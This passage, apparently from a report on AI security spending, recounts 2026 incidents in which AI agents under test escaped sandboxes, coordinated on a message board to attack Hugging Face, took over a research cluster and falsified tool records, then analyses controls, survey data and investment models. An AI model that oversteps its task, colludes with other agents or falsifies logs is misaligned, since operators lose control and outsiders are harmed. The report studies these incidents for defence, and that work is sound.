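Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is one in which the model acts against its developers' intentions. This reading fits the cases well because the models used an open connection and basic methods, and Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape. A properly closed network would have prevented all three breaches.

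Configuration contributed to the Hugging Face attack too. The agents all used the same package service, which didn't keep their activity separate, so they could exchange notes through it. Many also had tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. In later experiments, OpenAI found that agents could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it used the instructions and surrounding software of its public products.

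But some of the behaviour is hard to blame on configuration. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system belonged to a real company. Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but later concluded again that it was in a simulation. At OpenAI, agents described the attack on Hugging Face as outside their task and joined it anyway. Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90 per cent of them took part. A few refused, and some told other agents that the attack was unethical.

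The events of early July are the best evidence that a configuration fix may not work. OpenAI had closed the known route to administrator control, removed the shared credentials from new runs and wiped the message board, but agents got out again through the rebuilt service within about a day of the restart.

The second set-up was arguably faulty too, because the package service still had a connection to the internet. Without a route out, the agents couldn't have reached Hugging Face. But removing that route wouldn't address the harm that agents can do inside a closed network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, partly through a publicly known flaw that OpenAI hadn't patched on the machine they were running on. OpenAI had also launched tens of thousands of agents, and any agent that found a gap could tell the rest.

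Better instructions wouldn't have been enough either. If the hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and just one agent found the credentials that the others used. This is a rough illustration, since OpenAI's experiments were preliminary and measured a general tendency to compromise infrastructure.

The two explanations also overlap, because badly configured training can teach bad behaviour. OpenAI found that during one training run for its research model, agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits. Some solved tasks this way and received a reward, which made the behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names both misaligned behaviour and missing safeguards as causes.

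Anthropic finds it hopeful that its newest model was the one that stopped. It also cautions that the three models were in different situations, so the pattern could be chance.

Anthropic's breaches are therefore mainly evidence of faulty configuration, while the Hugging Face attack also involved badly behaved agents. Anyone building a test environment would be wise to plan for bad behaviour, which is the worse problem. The extra isolation takes some time and money and may prove unnecessary, but an outsider may be harmed if the builders wrongly assume that the agents will behave well.

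### What the organisations changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped training and using the model and those derived from it. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August. It also searched old training and test runs and found the Services Australia breach.

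OpenAI's permanent changes include stronger sandboxes, two independent layers of network controls and automated agents that continually attack the research environment to test it. The company now requires monitoring of the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before acting, in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff are on call at all hours for the most serious alerts, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

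OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have called the security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company had studied the incident and improved the monitor's ability to catch this kind of behaviour, so the monitor may do less well on a kind that nobody has studied. The response to alerts was also a problem, since people received one on 27 June and let the run continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake directly, because uncertainty now leads to a pause.

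Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It promised more continuous monitoring of test transcripts and stricter checks on contractors, and said it would make the repairs as though it alone were responsible. This is a sensible response to a misunderstanding, because each party then checks the network even if the other has promised to. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports that the company also temporarily halted some training and made organisational changes.

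Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in and replaced the affected credentials. The attack took place over a weekend, and the company changed its alerts so that serious ones now reach a responder within minutes on any day.

### Requirements for a test environment

The accounts support the requirements below. The last column shows which component of a security programme would do most of the work.

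| Requirement | Failure that supports it | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the agents as attackers who may cooperate and may attack the test environment itself | OpenAI didn't expect separate runs to coordinate | Threat modelling |
| Leave no route to the internet, even through a shared service; copy in the necessary packages beforehand | OpenAI's agents escaped through the package service | Policy, as a condition for starting |
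| Try to connect to the outside from within the environment before the first run and after every change | Anthropic and Irregular didn't know that the connection was open | Scanning for known routes, red teaming for unknown ones |
| Patch the machines and services that support the test | Agents took over an OpenAI machine through a publicly known flaw | Vulnerability scanning |
| Give each run its own credentials and storage | Shared credentials helped agents take over the package service in June, and shared storage let about 1,200 exchange messages in July | Policy |
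| Tell the agent which systems are in scope, and to stop if a target seems real or a task impossible | Anthropic's prompt set no limits on the search; unsolved tasks dominated OpenAI's message board | Policy |
| Watch runs as they happen, and pause them when an alert remains unexplained | OpenAI's staff let a suspicious run continue on 27 June | Monitoring and incident response |
| Keep the authoritative logs where the agents can't change them | Agents falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts from OpenAI, in small tests | Monitoring and incident response |
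| Agree in writing who checks the network, who watches the runs and who warns outsiders | Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other | Policy |
| Restart only when the people deciding have seen everything staff know about the incident | OpenAI restarted before its response leaders understood the message board | Policy, incident response |

Red teaming appears only once. The tests revealed how capable the agents were, as the test designers wanted, but the planning, supervision and repair around the tests failed. The US agencies' guidance of October 2026 covers some of the same topics.

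The evidence for nearly every requirement is that its absence contributed to a breach. This is good evidence that the measure is needed, but it doesn't show how well the measure works, and no organisation has published a trial of the whole set. The requirement on logs is a precaution, because Wijk and colleagues found only small-scale falsification, and OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The instruction to stop takes almost no effort to include, but it is probably the least dependable item, because Opus 4.7 carried on even after recognising that a system was real.

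A test on a closed network may underestimate what an agent could do with live access. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of when the added realism of live access justifies the risk. One compromise would be to run most tests on a closed network and reserve live access for a few runs that a person watches from start to finish.

The retailer doesn't need all ten measures to test a refund agent. The test copy can't pay out real money, but it can send email, so a tester could harm a real customer by persuading it to write to them. The engineers should block all outgoing mail except to the testers' own accounts. Before the red team starts, someone should send a message to an outside address and confirm that it doesn't get through.

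## How organisations divide their effort: the evidence

The 2026 breaches exposed failures mainly in policy and monitoring, but they don't show how organisations in general divide their effort. "Effort" can mean having a control, assigning staff to it or spending money on it, and these three measures can give different results.

Suppose the retailer hires one red team a year and has staff review flagged emails all year round, at the costs worked out earlier. In a survey of controls, it would report having both red teaming and monitoring. The red team works 25 days a year and the reviewers work about 23, but the red team costs £20,000, more than five times the reviewers' cost of about £3,700.

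Most surveys ask only whether a control exists.

### The missing budget figures

No published survey seems to show how organisations divide an AI security budget among threat modelling, policy, scanning, monitoring and red teaming. The closest evidence is a second-hand report on the website Claw Times of a survey by the news site VentureBeat, in which monitoring's share of security budgets rose from 24 per cent in February 2026 to 45 per cent in March. Few companies could move a fifth of their security budget in a month, so the percentages may instead be the share of respondents who named monitoring as a priority. The sample was also small, at 108 enterprises over three waves. If each wave had 36, chance alone could explain a change of about 21 points.

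Pentera's *AI Security & Exposure Benchmark 2026* (2026) surveyed 300 American chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives. It reports an average annual cybersecurity budget of $2.48 million and an average penetration testing budget of $300,000, or about 12 per cent. These budgets cover security across the whole company, and most of the spending may have nothing to do with AI. Pentera sells automated security testing, so it benefits if readers conclude they should test more.

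Pentera's other budget figures help explain why nobody has published a breakdown by component. Seventy-eight per cent of the companies paid for AI security from existing security budgets, 1 per cent had a dedicated budget, and 21 per cent expected to introduce one within a year. A company that pays from a general budget must decide how much of a shared log server or a security engineer's week counts as AI security before it can divide that amount among components.

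Other surveys show that spending is rising. Netskope (2026), a security company, found that 90 per cent of 1,253 cybersecurity professionals reported larger AI security budgets. TechInformed's *AI security plans outpace enterprise controls, report finds* says that 52 per cent of organisations in a survey for Check Point, another security company, were increasing dedicated AI security budgets. This is hard to reconcile with Pentera's 1 per cent, because a company can't increase a dedicated budget it doesn't have. Some of Check Point's respondents may have included in that budget any money they could identify as meant for AI.

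In March 2026, the consultancy BCG and the research firm GLG asked 302 respondents how their spending on 27 categories of security product would change. BCG's *Cybersecurity Budgets Are Growing Fast. AI Threats Are Growing Faster* (2026) reports that 54 per cent expected to spend more on threat intelligence, 46 per cent on vulnerability management, 46 per cent on systems that collect and search security logs, and 38 per cent on governance, risk and compliance. Each company counts equally in these figures, however large its expected increase. Red teaming was not one of the 27 categories.

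Even a complete record of purchases would be a poor measure of effort, because a company could work hard on policy and incident response while buying few products for either. In *AI security market shape*, Zeltser examined a catalogue of AI defence products and found many for the functions up to and including detection, which rely heavily on technology. There were far fewer for response and recovery, which depend more on people. Governance was among the least covered functions, partly because the catalogue leaves out general governance tools.

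Staffing figures are almost as rare. A security executive quoted in *AI Adoption Soars While Security Falls Behind* said that only 10 per cent of companies had dedicated AI security teams, and that the work usually fell to existing security or IT staff. This figure, too, only records whether a team exists, so a bank with 40 AI security specialists and a start-up with two would count equally.

### Which controls organisations have

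IANS, which advises security leaders, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm, surveyed 113 CISOs in the first half of 2026. IANS's *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of organisations had a stand-alone AI policy and 61 per cent were aligning with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Technical measures were much less common. Thirty-one per cent logged and monitored prompts, 19 per cent had defences against prompt injection, 16 per cent used AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing, and 15 per cent filtered outputs.

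If all 113 CISOs answered each question, the last three percentages represent about 21, 18 and 17 organisations, so their order means little. The gap between having a policy and logging prompts is far too wide to be due to chance.

Similarly, fewer organisations kept their lists up to date than made them. Sixty per cent had a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23 per cent periodically audited or recertified their AI inventory. Twenty-one per cent kept a dedicated inventory of non-human identities, which are accounts and credentials that software uses, and 14 per cent included them in access reviews. An access review can reveal that such an identity, like the support agent's account with the payment system, has gained a privilege it doesn't need.

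IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 29 per cent of organisations had tested their AI security, yet only 16 per cent used red teaming and adversarial testing. The two figures can both be true if the 29 per cent includes every organisation that has ever run a test and the 16 per cent includes only those that test as a continuing practice. A company that tested only once, before launching a chatbot, would then count only towards the 29 per cent. On this reading, about 15 of the 113 organisations had tested but did not do so as a continuing practice.

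Some respondents may instead have counted an ordinary penetration test of an AI product as testing, but not as AI-specific red teaming. In either case, the 16 per cent is the better guide to how many organisations do the work regularly. It doesn't measure how much they do, since the retailer's week of attacks and an afternoon with a list of hostile prompts could both count as a "yes". Thirty-seven per cent said that adversarial testing wasn't currently a priority, so many of the organisations without it had apparently chosen not to do it.

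Three other surveys allow a rough comparison. Only 70 of the 302 respondents to BCG's survey answered its question about AI controls. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* comes from a company that sells threat detection. SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents* reports figures from NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents. Both vendors gain if readers worry about gaps in their own defences.

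| | IANS (113 CISOs) | BCG (70 respondents) | Darktrace | NeuralTrust, in SecurityInfoWatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 66% have a stand-alone AI policy | 41% use formal AI governance processes | 37% have a formal AI policy | No figure |
| Scanning | No figure | No figure | No figure | 16% check their AI supply chain |
| Monitoring | 31% log and monitor prompts | 23% monitor and log agents | 42% monitor models or detect drift | 42% monitor agents' activity |
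| Red teaming | 16% use AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing | No figure | No figure | 19% conduct adversarial testing |
| Controls on prompts | 19% have injection defences | 16% detect injection | 34% filter prompts or use other input and output controls | No figure |

The table has no row for threat modelling because none of these results covers it, so we can't tell from them whether companies do a lot of it or almost none.

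Policy is more common than monitoring in the IANS and BCG figures but less common in Darktrace's. Differences in the surveys' wording probably explain much of this. Darktrace's 42 per cent for monitoring includes drift detection, which isn't designed to reveal attacks. Darktrace also let respondents say they were still discussing a policy, and 52 per cent did. Another 31 per cent of BCG's respondents were piloting governance processes, which would raise its 41 per cent to 72 per cent, close to IANS's figure.

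In Darktrace's survey, the share of organisations with a formal AI policy fell from 45 per cent in the 2025 edition to 37 per cent in 2026. Companies rarely abolish such policies, so the later survey may have reached different kinds of company, or respondents may have become stricter about what counts as formal. In the SANS survey discussed under security policy, the share of practitioners reporting a formal programme hardly changed.

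The wording of a survey question affects even how many companies report having no controls. In Darktrace's survey, 4 per cent of respondents reported no controls against the risks of generative AI, whereas 25 per cent of NeuralTrust's respondents reported no AI-specific controls. A company that limits who can log in to its chatbot has a control in Darktrace's sense, but might not call it AI-specific.

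BCG reports that the median organisation had implemented one AI security control. It also reports that respondents with seven or more "active" controls suffered a significant impact from AI threats less often than those with three or fewer. One group had 18 people and the other had 26. These group sizes conflict with a median of one, which would put at least 35 of the 70 respondents in the group with three or fewer. BCG probably counted pilots as active. Either way, the comparison is weak evidence that controls work, because companies with many controls may also have better security staff.

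The low figures for red teaming may partly reflect older habits in cybersecurity. In early 2024, the UK government surveyed 350 businesses that were using AI or planning to, and it also asked about their general cybersecurity practices, separately from AI. Seventy-two per cent had a formal policy, 55 per cent had used security monitoring tools in the past year, 48 per cent had carried out a vulnerability audit, and 33 per cent had done penetration testing.

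Organisations that have a policy do not always apply it. In the Check Point survey, 45 per cent of organisations had documented AI policies, but only 14 per cent enforced and audited them. Netskope found that 7 per cent enforced policies in real time.

Surveys of CISOs may also make things look better than they are. Heimdal, another security vendor, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the UK and the US. According to the announcement on TechRound, 29 per cent of senior executives in the US said their organisation had AI risk under control, against 7 per cent of the mid-level staff who manage that risk. In the UK the figures were 18 and 11 per cent. Heimdal calls this a divide within the same organisations, but, as with the SANS survey, the two groups may have worked for different employers.

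### Old tools and unsettled ownership

In the summer of 2026, Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked security professionals how they protected AI and who made the decisions. Zeltser explained in the invitation, *AI security survey*, that existing surveys covered adoption, incidents and policies but not these questions. More than 300 people responded, and the results appeared in September as the *AI Security Decisions Report*. The respondents probably care more about AI security than their colleagues do, because they chose to answer an open invitation.

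Respondents most often secured AI with their existing general-purpose tools and processes. Features built in by AI and cloud providers came next, then controls developed in-house, and products made specifically for AI security came last. Pentera's *AI is Spreading Faster Than Companies Can Secure it, CISO Survey Finds* (2026) reports similar results. Seventy-five per cent of the CISOs said their companies extended controls designed for other purposes to cover AI, and 11 per cent had tools designed to protect AI systems. Half named a lack of internal expertise as a top challenge, and 36 per cent named a shortage of AI-specific tools.

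Old tools are right for much of the retailer's system, such as its servers and software packages, but they would miss the instruction in the solved-case note for the agent to refund whole orders.

Zeltser and Yu found that dedicated controls were least common for the software that connects an agent's model to its tools, the data that flows through the agent as it works, and the credentials it acts with. Respondents most often named the data and the credentials as their greatest worry. At the retailer, the data would be the emails and knowledge-base notes, and the credentials would be those of the refund account.

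An organisation without dedicated AI controls may still be protected. The limit that stopped the retailer from refunding the same kettle twice is ordinary payment code, and a survey respondent might not have listed it as an AI control. Surveys that count AI-specific controls can therefore miss some of the most useful defences.

Many organisations haven't settled who is responsible. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, fewer than half named the CISO or central security leadership, the most common answer. One in eight shared responsibility among several leaders with no primary owner, and another one in eight hadn't established who was responsible. In the Check Point survey, 44 per cent named the CISO, 40 per cent a committee and 36 per cent IT leadership. These add up to 120 per cent, so some respondents must have named more than one.

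A 2026 poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and audit, got a very different result. Intelligibberish's *56% of Security Teams Can't Tell You How Fast They'd Kill Their AI* (2026) reports that 28 per cent of respondents named the board or executives, 18 per cent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 per cent the CISO, while one in five didn't know. The question was about AI governance, which includes privacy, fairness and legal liability, so a respondent whose CISO runs AI security could reasonably have answered "the board".

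Unclear responsibility may leave AI assets without dedicated controls. Respondents whose organisations hadn't established who was responsible were about twice as likely to have no dedicated control for any AI asset as those with an accountable CISO. Zeltser suggests that many of these organisations haven't yet made a deliberate decision about securing AI. However, the group includes only about 40 people, and some of their employers may use little AI and so have had no reason to appoint an owner or buy controls.

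Survey answers also vary on how much people supervise AI. In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 36 per cent of respondents said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they happen, 26 per cent said that people review selected decisions afterwards, and 11 per cent said that people step in only when alerted. Another 20 per cent didn't know which method their organisation used. Approving every action takes far more staff time than answering alerts, and asking only whether an organisation has human oversight would miss this difference.

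### What security companies sell

*Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes a survey of 50 companies that sell AI security services, about half of those known to operate in the UK. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked each company to name its most popular services for each stage of an AI system's life.

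Providers mentioned penetration testing most often, and for AI it often included red teaming and other adversarial tests of the model. They mentioned threat modelling and vulnerability assessment less often. No service for deployment, maintenance or end of life had more than a handful of mentions. Many providers described bespoke or experimental ways of monitoring a running system, and 27 per cent offered nothing to help customers dispose of data and models.

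Organisations report nearly the reverse, with policies common and red teaming rare. Both results can be right, because a company can write its own AI policy in a week, but few have staff who can attack a language model, so they are more likely to buy testing. The share of sellers offering a service is also weak evidence of the share of customers who use it.

Providers rated their clients' interest at 7.2 out of 10 for secure development and 6.2 for deployment, maintenance and end of life. This is consistent with there being fewer services to choose from for the later stages, though the averages come from only 41 and 37 companies respectively.

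Most of the 236 services were either free to the customer (35 per cent) or cost at least £50,000 a year (37 per cent). DSIT concludes that this wide range makes cost less likely to be a significant barrier for small organisations. That seems optimistic, because a free service and an expensive one may do very different jobs. The invented £8,000 penetration test from the red-teaming section would fall between these two groups, where DSIT found comparatively few services.

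### What has changed since 2020

Microsoft researchers published one of the earliest studies of how companies defend machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed the developers and security staff responsible at 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. Three organisations said they secured their ML systems, 22 said they didn't, and three government bodies gave no satisfactory answer. Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning.

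Kumar and colleagues also asked about staff, which few later surveys have done. Only six of the 28 organisations were ready to assign people to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning seemed "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware. The sample left out start-ups and leant towards fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, so a typical company was probably doing even less.

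*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) describes another early study with similar findings. Boenisch and colleagues studied 72 participants and found that ML practitioners had little awareness of security and privacy threats because they put functionality first.

By early 2024, many more businesses claimed to have security practices for AI. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), the UK survey mentioned above, included 239 businesses that were already using AI. Forty per cent reported security practices specifically for it, 47 per cent had none and 13 per cent were unsure. Of the businesses that had or planned such practices, 29 per cent couldn't describe them when asked. The most common description, given by 27 per cent, was "firewalls for AI". Some interviewees didn't work in IT, so they may have been unable to describe practices that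 their business did have.

The newest official figure looks like a decline. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), conducted between August and December 2025, found that 24 per cent of businesses had practices to manage the security risks of AI. Another 38 per cent planned to introduce them within a year, and 31 per cent had no plans to do so.

The two surveys covered different groups. The 24 per cent is a share of businesses that were using AI, adopting it or considering it, which together made up 31 per cent of all businesses. Only 21 per cent of all businesses had adopted AI tools. Even if every business with security practices was among these adopters, only about 35 per cent of adopters would have them. That is still below 40 per cent, but the 2024 survey deliberately over-represented medium and large businesses, and DSIT warned that it didn't represent businesses as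 a whole. The later survey aims to do so and gives a better picture of ordinary companies, but comparing the two doesn't establish whether practice improved or declined.

Comparing 2020 with 2026 is just as difficult, since IANS's 113 CISOs are a different group from Kumar's 28 organisations. Awareness seems to have grown, though. Few of the organisations in 2020 knew the subject, while two thirds of IANS's had an AI policy in 2026. The worries have changed too. In 2020, ten organisations chose data poisoning as the attack that would do most harm, more than chose any other. In 2026, Zeltser and Yu's respondents worried most about the data and credentials that agents use while running.

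Organisations have continued to rely on their providers for machine learning security. One respondent in 2020 used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply "robust algorithms and platforms". Respondents in 2026 turned to their providers' built-in features before building their own controls.

### Buyers, builders and frontier developers

Some differences between organisations come from how they obtain AI. A company that only buys AI services can't scan the model's weights or inspect its training data, but it can write rules for staff, limit which systems the service can reach, and ask the provider what tests it has done. In the 2024 UK survey, 31 per cent of businesses that bought off-the-shelf AI had AI-specific security practices, compared with 40 per cent of all AI users. Having no such practices could be reasonable for a firm that uses a chatbot to draft adverts,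 but it is harder to justify if the chatbot can read customer records.

Buyers don't seem to demand much security from suppliers either. When DSIT asked all 350 businesses whether they expected AI companies to build in specific security features, 39 per cent said no and 33 per cent were unsure.

Firm size complicates the comparison, because small firms are more likely to buy ready-made products and less likely to have formal security. In the 2025/2026 survey, 31 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten employees had a cybersecurity policy and 21 per cent had an incident response plan, compared with 89 and 76 per cent of large businesses. Contractors managed security for 44 per cent of the smallest businesses, and the owner of such a business may not know which controls the contractor has installed.

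Companies that build applications, as the retailer did, have more to protect and more ways to protect it. In the 2024 survey, 63 per cent of businesses that had outsourced the development of their AI had specific security practices, about twice the rate for off-the-shelf buyers. That group included only 35 businesses, so the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower. But businesses that developed AI in-house were no more likely than average to have such practices.

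*The Governance Gap* (2026) reports a survey that the investment firm Georgian ran in March and April 2026, covering 252 technical decision-makers at companies that sell software to other businesses. These companies relied more on manual controls for their AI products than for internal IT, where they often mixed automated and manual controls. Manual work takes staff time with every release, so these companies may be putting more effort into security than a list of their tools would suggest. Manual checks are also easier to skip when a launch is late.

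Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, do security work on a much larger scale than other companies, few of which need to review billions of test runs. OpenAI's search of its old logs, which found the Services Australia breach, cost more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. At that rate, five days would use up the average annual cybersecurity budget in Pentera's survey. Frontier developers have to protect valuable model weights from theft, and in 2026 they also had to protect outsiders from their own agents.

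The search was a response to an emergency, so its cost is a poor guide to what OpenAI normally spends on monitoring. The best-known staffing figure comes from August 2026, when Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. This is a large commitment compared with the 2020 interviews, in which most organisations weren't ready to assign anyone. But the figure combines three kinds of work, and a reliability engineer may spend months preventing failures unrelated to attackers. It also leaves out the people who were already doing this work, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of Anthropic's staff works on security.

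## Choosing a division of effort: models and rules of thumb

How well companies spend their security budgets depends on how much harm the spending on each component prevents, and even a complete record of that spending wouldn't show this. Economists have a simple model for setting the total budget, and practitioners have several rules of thumb for deciding what to do first.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

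Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. Their model uses four quantities:

- *v* is the vulnerability, the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
- *L* is the potential loss, meaning the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability that someone attacks.
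- *z* is the extra spending on security.
- *S(z, v)* is the probability that an attack still succeeds after that spending.

The expected loss is *vL* before the spending and *SL* after it, so the net benefit is (*v* − *S*)*L* − *z*. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. A company gets the largest net benefit by spending until another dollar would prevent exactly one dollar of expected loss.

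In an invented example, *S* = *v*/(1 + *az*), with *v* = 0.5, *L* = $4 million and *a* = 1/$100,000. The first $100,000 lowers the probability of a breach from 50 to 25 per cent, but the next $100,000 lowers it only to about 17 per cent. An extra dollar prevents *avL*/(1 + *az*)² of expected loss. That amount equals one dollar when (1 + *az*)² = 20, so the best level of spending is about $347,000, which reduces the expected loss from $2 million to about $447,000.

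For the two classes of function that Gordon and Loeb studied, optimal spending never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. The ceiling here is about $736,000, more than twice the optimum. A company that spent up to the ceiling would be about $181,000 worse off than at the optimum, counting both spending and remaining expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable asset isn't always the best one to spend on. In their second class of function, *S* = *v*^(*az*+1), very vulnerable assets are extremely expensive to protect. With a potential loss of $400,000 and the same *a* as above, it is best to spend nothing if *v* is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7. Prompt injection may be such a case. If more training barely improves the support agent's resistance, the retailer should put the money into its payment checks instead.

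Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37 per cent ceiling holds for every function that fits their assumptions. In 2006, Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it doesn't, by constructing functions for which the best spending comes close to 50 per cent of the expected loss, or close to 100 per cent if one technical condition is relaxed. For example, suppose spending $1.9 million would eliminate an expected loss of $2 million, and each dollar spent would reduce the loss by the same amount. Each dollar would then save about $1.05, so the company should spend the full $1.9 million.

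Baryshnikov and Lelarge independently proved that the ceiling holds for a broader class of functions, as Ebel and Mitra (2023) note in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*. In this class, each extra dollar removes at most the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it.

### Dividing a budget between two components

Gordon and Loeb's model has only one kind of spending, but it is easy to add a second. Suppose a company has $400,000 for scanning and monitoring, and an attack must get past both. It spends *x* on scanning and *y* on monitoring, in thousands of dollars, and the remaining probability of a breach is

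*v* / ((1 + *x*/50)(1 + *y*/150)).

The parameters are invented. With these values, halving the risk takes $50,000 of scanning or $150,000 of monitoring. The table still uses *v* = 0.5 and *L* = $4 million.

| Scanning | Monitoring | Remaining probability of a breach | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0 | 5.6% | $222,000 |
| $250,000 | $150,000 | 4.2% | $167,000 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 4.3% | $171,000 |
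| $100,000 | $300,000 | 5.6% | $222,000 |
| 0 | $400,000 | 13.6% | $545,000 |

The best split is $250,000 and $150,000. At that point, spending another $1,000 on either component would remove about a third of one per cent of the remaining risk. At any other split, the company could reduce its risk by moving money to the component with the higher return.

An even split is less than $5,000 worse than the best one. If real components behave like this, a company gains little by working out the exact division, but can lose a lot by putting nearly everything into the wrong component.

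The best split also depends on the size of the budget. The first $100,000 should all go to scanning, because up to that point another $1,000 of scanning removes more risk than the first $1,000 of monitoring would. A small company that does no monitoring may therefore be making a sensible choice, at least in this model.

Spending $400,000 is too much for this company, because even at the best split the last $1,000 prevents only about $556 of expected loss. By Gordon and Loeb's test, the company should spend about $293,000 in total, roughly two thirds of it on scanning.

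### Where the formula fails for machine learning

A company can't look up *a*, the effectiveness of its spending. The table below repeats the first example with different values.

| Spending that halves the risk (1/*a*) | Best spending | Remaining expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $199,000 | $224,000 |
| $100,000 | $347,000 | $447,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $2,000,000 | 0 | $2,000,000 |

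A modest amount of security spending is enough if it is very effective, and none is worthwhile if it is very ineffective. A company that knew only that *a* lay somewhere in this range couldn't tell whether to spend nothing or half a million dollars.

Evidence about the shape of *S* is scarce even for ordinary software. Willemson's later paper, *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, discusses a Japanese study of email viruses that favoured Gordon and Loeb's second class over their first. He calls this evidence "rather remote", because the study compared only those two classes and some other function might fit better. In machine learning, a new model may also respond differently to the same defences, so an earlier estimate of *a* may no longer apply.

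The formula also assumes that attackers don't respond to the defences. But a thief who can't get in through the retailer's inbox may try its knowledge base instead.

British banks met this problem when they began to require a PIN for card payments. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) describes how fraud in shops declined, while fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose sharply. The banks had expected some of this shift, but not how quickly criminals would make it.

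Attackers also decide how hard to try. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the attacker knows the chance of success and makes as many attempts as are worth their cost. If an attempt costs *c* and a success brings in *G*, attacking stops being worthwhile once the chance of success per attempt falls to 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*). For a £60 refund and an email that costs a penny to send, this threshold is about 1 in 6,000, and the retailer probably can't make a language model that resistant. But if every claim requires a real return with £3 of postage, the threshold rises to about 1 in 20, so the added expense could deter a thief long before the model became reliable.

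Ebel and Mitra's *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that the best amount to spend against such an attacker is generally well above Gordon and Loeb's figure, and can equal the full potential loss.

Another difficulty is that some components are worth little alone. In the two-component formula, scanning reduces risk even if the company spends nothing on monitoring, but a classifier's alerts reduce risk only if staff act on them in time. If a classifier detects half of all attacks and staff act in time on a fifth of its alerts, the company stops 10 per cent of attacks. A better classifier that detects 90 per cent raises this to 18 per cent. If the company instead keeps the old classifier and staff act in time on three fifths of its alerts, it stops 30 per cent.

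Testing and repair depend on each other in the same way, as the growing backlog of unrepaired findings showed. For such pairs, the company should ask which one is limiting the other. Spending may also have no effect until it reaches a minimum, such as the wages of enough people to cover nights and weekends. Gordon and Loeb assume that the company already has basic security in place and faces no new fixed costs of this kind.

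### Four rules for ordering the work

Since few companies can estimate these functions, most need a simpler way to decide.

One rule of thumb is to build the inventory and basic controls first. For an ML system, the basics would include logins on every server, safe model formats, narrow permissions for agents, and logs. Once a company has the central inventory that Grzelak and colleagues recommend, its security staff can trace an attacker's possible routes and test whether they would detect an attacker using them. Most basics are cheap, and the other components depend on them, since a scanner can't check a server that nobody has listed.

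*Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance* (Hastings and Sethumadhavan, 2025) offers some support for a compulsory minimum. It simulates ransomware attacks on thousands of companies, which were better off overall when each had to invest at least 2 per cent of its resources in security every round than when each freely chose what was best for itself. The simulation models the amount spent across an economy and doesn't distinguish between controls, so it supports setting a minimum but doesn't show which controls that minimum should include.

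The weakness of "basics first" is that it doesn't make clear when the basics are finished. A company could spend two years perfecting its inventory while its agent paid fraudulent refund claims. Finishing the basics might not prevent the failure either, since the retailer could have completed every item above and still refunded the same kettle twice.

A second rule is to spend according to the threat model. This directs money towards the company's own likely losses, but teams often apply it by spending most on the highest-ranked threat, which can be a mistake. Suppose refund emails are expected to lose the retailer £50,000 a year, and a £20,000 control would halve that. False claims about lost parcels lose it £10,000, but a £1,000 check of courier records would prevent 80 per cent of that. The parcel check saves £8 for every pound spent and the refund control saves £1.25, so the retailer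 should buy the parcel check first and then the refund control.

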